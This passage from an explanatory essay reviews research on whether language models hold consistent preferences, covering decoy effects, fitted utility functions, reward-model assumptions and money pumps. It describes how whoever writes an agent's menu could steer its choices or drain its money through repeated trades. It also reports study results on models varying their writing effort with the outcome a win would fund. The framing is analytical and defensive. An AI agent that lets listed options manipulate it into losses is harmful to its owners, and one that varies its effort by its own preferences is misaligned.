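Whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference. The models also copied loss aversion from a paper that describes it as a bias, which may help explain why Valkanova and Yordanov's warning about decoys worked so poorly.

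These experiments show that models can copy a reported bias, but are weaker evidence that models acquired their own biases by copying reports. The descriptions were in the prompt, and in the experiment with research papers the prompt also instructed the models to use only the information provided, so some of the copying may have been instruction-following. When GPT-4o received no paper, its loss aversion was only 1.09. Its training text presumably includes many accounts of strong loss aversion, so training on them was evidently not enough to make the model adopt the bias.

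*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on describing the behavior in the prompt. To create a "digital twin" of a person, the researchers gave a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new ones as the person would. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20. In one experiment, the researchers reminded people about accuracy to try to make them more careful about sharing false but entertaining news. Such reminders had worked for political news in earlier research.

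The reminders had no detectable effect on people in the new experiment, but they worked on the twins. Among those willing to share such stories, two kinds of reminder widened the twins' gap between true and false headlines by 14 and 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for people. The twins therefore matched the published finding more closely than they matched the people they were supposed to represent. They may have learned the finding from their training text, but Peng and colleagues suggest another reason, that entertaining stories do not appeal to a language model as they do to people.

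Imitation would also explain why the models in Sun and colleagues' experiment matched people's choices better than they matched people's sensitivity to price and quality. People often write about buying something nice as a reward but rarely about how much a higher price would have affected their decision, so a model could learn the first pattern from text without learning the second. A model that inferred what the shopper wants could produce the same mismatch, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

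Context effects do not require imitation either, since Chen and colleagues' agent learned the attraction effect from rewards alone. If limited capacity causes the effects in language models, they should approach zero as models improve, whereas if imitation causes them, they should approach their size in people, which could mean getting stronger. The increase from the smallest Gemma model to the largest fits imitation better, while the decrease among the Qwen models fits either explanation. Sun and colleagues did not give the same questions to people, so we do not know which of these models was closest to the human effect.

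## Whether one utility function fits a language model's choices

The experiments with decoys and cues each change one thing about a choice. Another approach is to collect thousands of a model's choices and test whether a single utility function, which gives each option one number, can account for all of them. We could treat the model as having context-independent preferences only if those numbers stayed the same when the menu or the wording of the question changed.

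Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models saw two descriptions at a time and had to name the one they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers combined the answers. They then fitted a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome varies around its own mean μ with its own variance σ²:

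P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

For example, if two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should pick the first about 76% of the time.

This formula better predicted the choices of larger and more capable models. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that picked a random winner for every pair would produce them in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

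### What pairs cannot show

Suppose an agent picks B over A, B over D and A over D. These choices fit the ranking B, A, D. If the agent then picks A when all three are on the menu, its choice between A and B has reversed, as in the example with cars. A test made only of pairs could not detect this reversal, however many pairs it included. A utility function with that ranking would fit every choice in the test but wrongly predict that the agent picks B from the menu of three.

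Another of Mazeika and colleagues' tests comes closer to varying the menu. They asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option in just over 60% of cases. That is far better than chance on a long list, but the test did not add or remove options, so it cannot show whether the menu caused the models to answer differently in the other cases.

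*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested the same models on both pairs and menus of three. Each portfolio had an expected return and a level of risk, and the third portfolio was worse than both of the others on each. The study's IIA index is 2 / (1 + k), where k is the factor by which the third portfolio changes the odds between the first two. The last column here shows the k that matches each model's average index:

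| Model | Triples without a cycle | IIA index | Matching change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 0.12 | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.30 | 5.6-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 100% | 0.50 | 3-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 0.92 | 1.2-fold |

Nearly perfect consistency across pairs therefore says little about whether the odds will survive a longer menu.

The index makes decisive models look worse, though. An extra percentage point of return raises Gemma 4's log-odds of choosing a portfolio by roughly 1.5 and Llama's by 0.04. Adding the third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's choices about as much as a 2-point change in return would, and Llama's about as much as a 4-point change, so Llama was no more stable. The models' rankings of the portfolios mostly stayed the same, and the shifts mattered only when two portfolios were close in value. The third portfolio was worse than both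 of the others, so it was not a decoy for either. Models with low scores also tended to favor a particular position in the list, which may explain part of the shift.

### Does coherence grow with scale?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tests choices between real tasks instead of descriptions of the world, confirms that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reach a different conclusion with a harder test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. If a model has a stable utility function, making a statement more desirable should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

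The models usually ordered the strengths correctly, picking the stronger of two versions 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with another statement, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences, on average, had no dip. This test is strict because a single dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of sequences would pass. The result is therefore compatible with preferences that mostly move in the right direction.

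Pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. Among the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models followed the rules of expected utility theory better when they reasoned. One of those rules is also called independence, but it concerns lotteries and is not IIA.

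Even a good fit may not predict what a model does outside the test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted their choices in 94% of held-out pairs. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who did not know the outcomes preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time.

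The preferences may still be meaningful, because a conscientious writer might do equally good work for any sponsor. The models also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) likewise found that standard preference tests did not consistently predict choices in three games about cooperation. Models of behavior fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others, so the choices followed some stable pattern.

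### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

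P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. This holds if every option has one score and the same kind of independent noise. A then scores higher than B, so A's lead over C is at least as large as B's.

Seven open models compared every pair in four sets of 50 items. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the condition and compared this with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. The models' shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and in every case when the comparison used only answers to the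 same wording in the same order.

This rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows unequal noise, which alone can violate the condition. Suppose A has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. A then beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 70% of the time. But their formula cannot produce a cycle in which each option usually beats the next, because the option with the higher mean always wins more often. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

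They suggest that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, although no single ranking contains a cycle. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out choices as well as or better than a single ranking. For the self-driving car, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's seemed to require almost five, although the method is less reliable with that many.

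Different rankings do not necessarily reflect different values. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so the model was probably systematically confused about it.

If a model uses several rankings, that could explain why it breaks IIA, as in the bus problem, where some commuters prefer cars and others prefer buses, but it cannot explain an attraction effect that violates regularity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that a group of people with fixed but different rankings always satisfies regularity, and the same reasoning applies to rankings inside one model. A decoy could raise the target's share only if adding it changed how often the model used each ranking.

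### Prices that do not fit together

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. They described a traveler's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most this person would pay for a single item, and how much the price of the second of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

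Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y. X is on sale for $300 and Y for $350. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y $150 more, so Y's price could rise by $50 before the person became indifferent between the flights. If the model answers that it could rise by only $20, no single set of values fits all three answers.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. For each of nine groups of questions, Ford and colleagues looked for the set of values that best fit the model's average answers. Five models failed the test of a perfect fit in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen's answers probably varied more, which makes a failure harder to detect. Its better result doesn't show that it was more consistent, since its average error for hotels was the largest of all.

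The average error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of question, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of cases, the answers clearly favored opposite offers. In those cases, an agent that used one kind of question would book a different room from an agent that used the other.

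The test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally, and it had no human comparison group. People's stated prices are also inconsistent. The result is still relevant to context dependence, because the first question shows an item alone and the second shows it beside another. The answers could disagree because of the second item or because the questions are worded differently, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

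### What reward models assume

Developers also build a single utility function into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a language model's responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

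P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Here r is the reward model's score. This formula is a softmax over two options, so it assumes that raters satisfy IIA, and so does the version for longer lists.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how training can go wrong when the odds of raters choosing one response over another depend on the other options. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. If raters compare one response of each kind, the popular kind wins 60% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Now suppose raters choose among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match them, the reward model must score the unpopular response higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29. Training then pushes the language model toward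 the kind of response that most raters like less.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this failure with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the reward model. They used short responses from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated raters chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. When the reward model was trained on pairs, it picked the raters' favorite in about 70% of new tests. When it was trained on lists with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, it did so less than half the time. In those lists, the three GPT-4 responses split the 70%, so raters chose each of them about 23% of the time and the single GPT-3.5 response 30% of the time.

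Most developers use pairs, and Xu and colleagues say the problem is not pronounced with them. It can still occur if the pairs come from a larger set. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses B, R, G and 40% rank them R, G, B. Most raters prefer B to R, but R beats G every time, while B beats G only 60% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, R wins the most comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it the highest score. Without G, B would have the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with the same kind of reversal, in which adding a third response to the data changed which of the other two the trained model produced.

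These failures come from mixed tastes and near-duplicates, but decoys could cause a different one. If a list included a flawed copy of one response, the original might get extra votes because of the attraction effect, and the reward model would then score it too high.

A language model can violate IIA even if its reward model satisfies it. The reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, and when an agent is shopping, that prompt includes the menu. The response "Buy A" can therefore have a high score when the menu includes a decoy and a low score when it doesn't, and both scores can be consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula.

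### Trading an agent into a loss

If an agent's preferences depend on which options are listed, whoever writes the list can steer its choices. Decoys steered GPT-4's choices between job candidates in this way. If the agent can trade repeatedly, whoever writes the list may be able to take its money without giving it anything in return.

Suppose an agent manages a company's data storage and can use plan A or plan B. When only these two are available, it values B at $3 more than A. When a decoy D, which is worse than A but not clearly worse than B, is also available, it values A at $3 more than B. The agent starts with A, and a trader charges $2 for every swap:

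| Offer | Agent's choice | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep A, or swap to B | Swaps to B, for a gain of $3 − $2 | $2 |
| Keep B, or swap to A or D | Swaps to A, for a gain of $3 − $2 | $4 |

The agent is back where it started with $4 less, although each swap looked worthwhile given the menu it saw. Ten rounds would cost $40. Economists call this a money pump. The usual kind requires a cycle in pairwise preferences, which the models in the portfolio study rarely had. Because this one works without such a cycle, a model could pass every test of transitivity and still lose money this way.

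The trader can keep profiting only if the decoy reverses the agent's preference. If the decoy only changed the odds of choosing each plan or narrowed the gap between their values, as dividing both values by the same number does, an agent that always took the higher-valued plan would stop trading once it had B. The decoy shifts the relative value of the two plans by $6 in total, so the agent will never pay the trader more than $6 a round.

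Keeping a record of what it has held is a simpler way for an agent to avoid a money pump than adopting a single utility function. The agent can then refuse any trade that would return it to the same position with less money. In the example, it would pay $2 for B and then refuse to pay for A, whatever decoy the trader added. Its preferences would still depend on the menu, but the trader could collect only one fee. This weakens the common argument that capable agents will end up with a single utility function because any other agent would lose money.

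Another solution is to have two fixed rankings, such as one by price and one by quality, and to swap only for an option that ranks higher on both. If A is cheaper and B is better quality, this agent keeps whichever it has. With a single utility function, these choices would mean that A and B were equally good, so a small discount on A should make the agent give up B. This agent still keeps B, because B is better quality. It has no single utility function, but no series of swaps can leave it worse off on either ranking.

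Both rules have drawbacks. The first agent needs a complete record, which it may lack if a company runs thousands of its sessions on one account. A trader could then offer the first swap in one session and the second in another. The second agent passes up trades that a sensible owner would want, such as accepting slightly lower quality for a much lower price.

A seller may need only one trade to exploit the agent. Suppose the company agrees with the agent's choice when only A and B are available, so B is worth $3 more than A. With D on the menu, the agent would still buy A at a markup of almost $3, and the company would lose nearly $6 on one purchase. A record of past trades would not help, because the agent has not gone back to an earlier option. Scoring each option on its own would prevent the loss. Removing every option that is worse than another in all respects before comparing the rest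 would stop simple decoys, but it would not stop compromise effects or persuasive descriptions. The company could also have the agent collect offers from several sellers, so that no single seller writes the whole menu.
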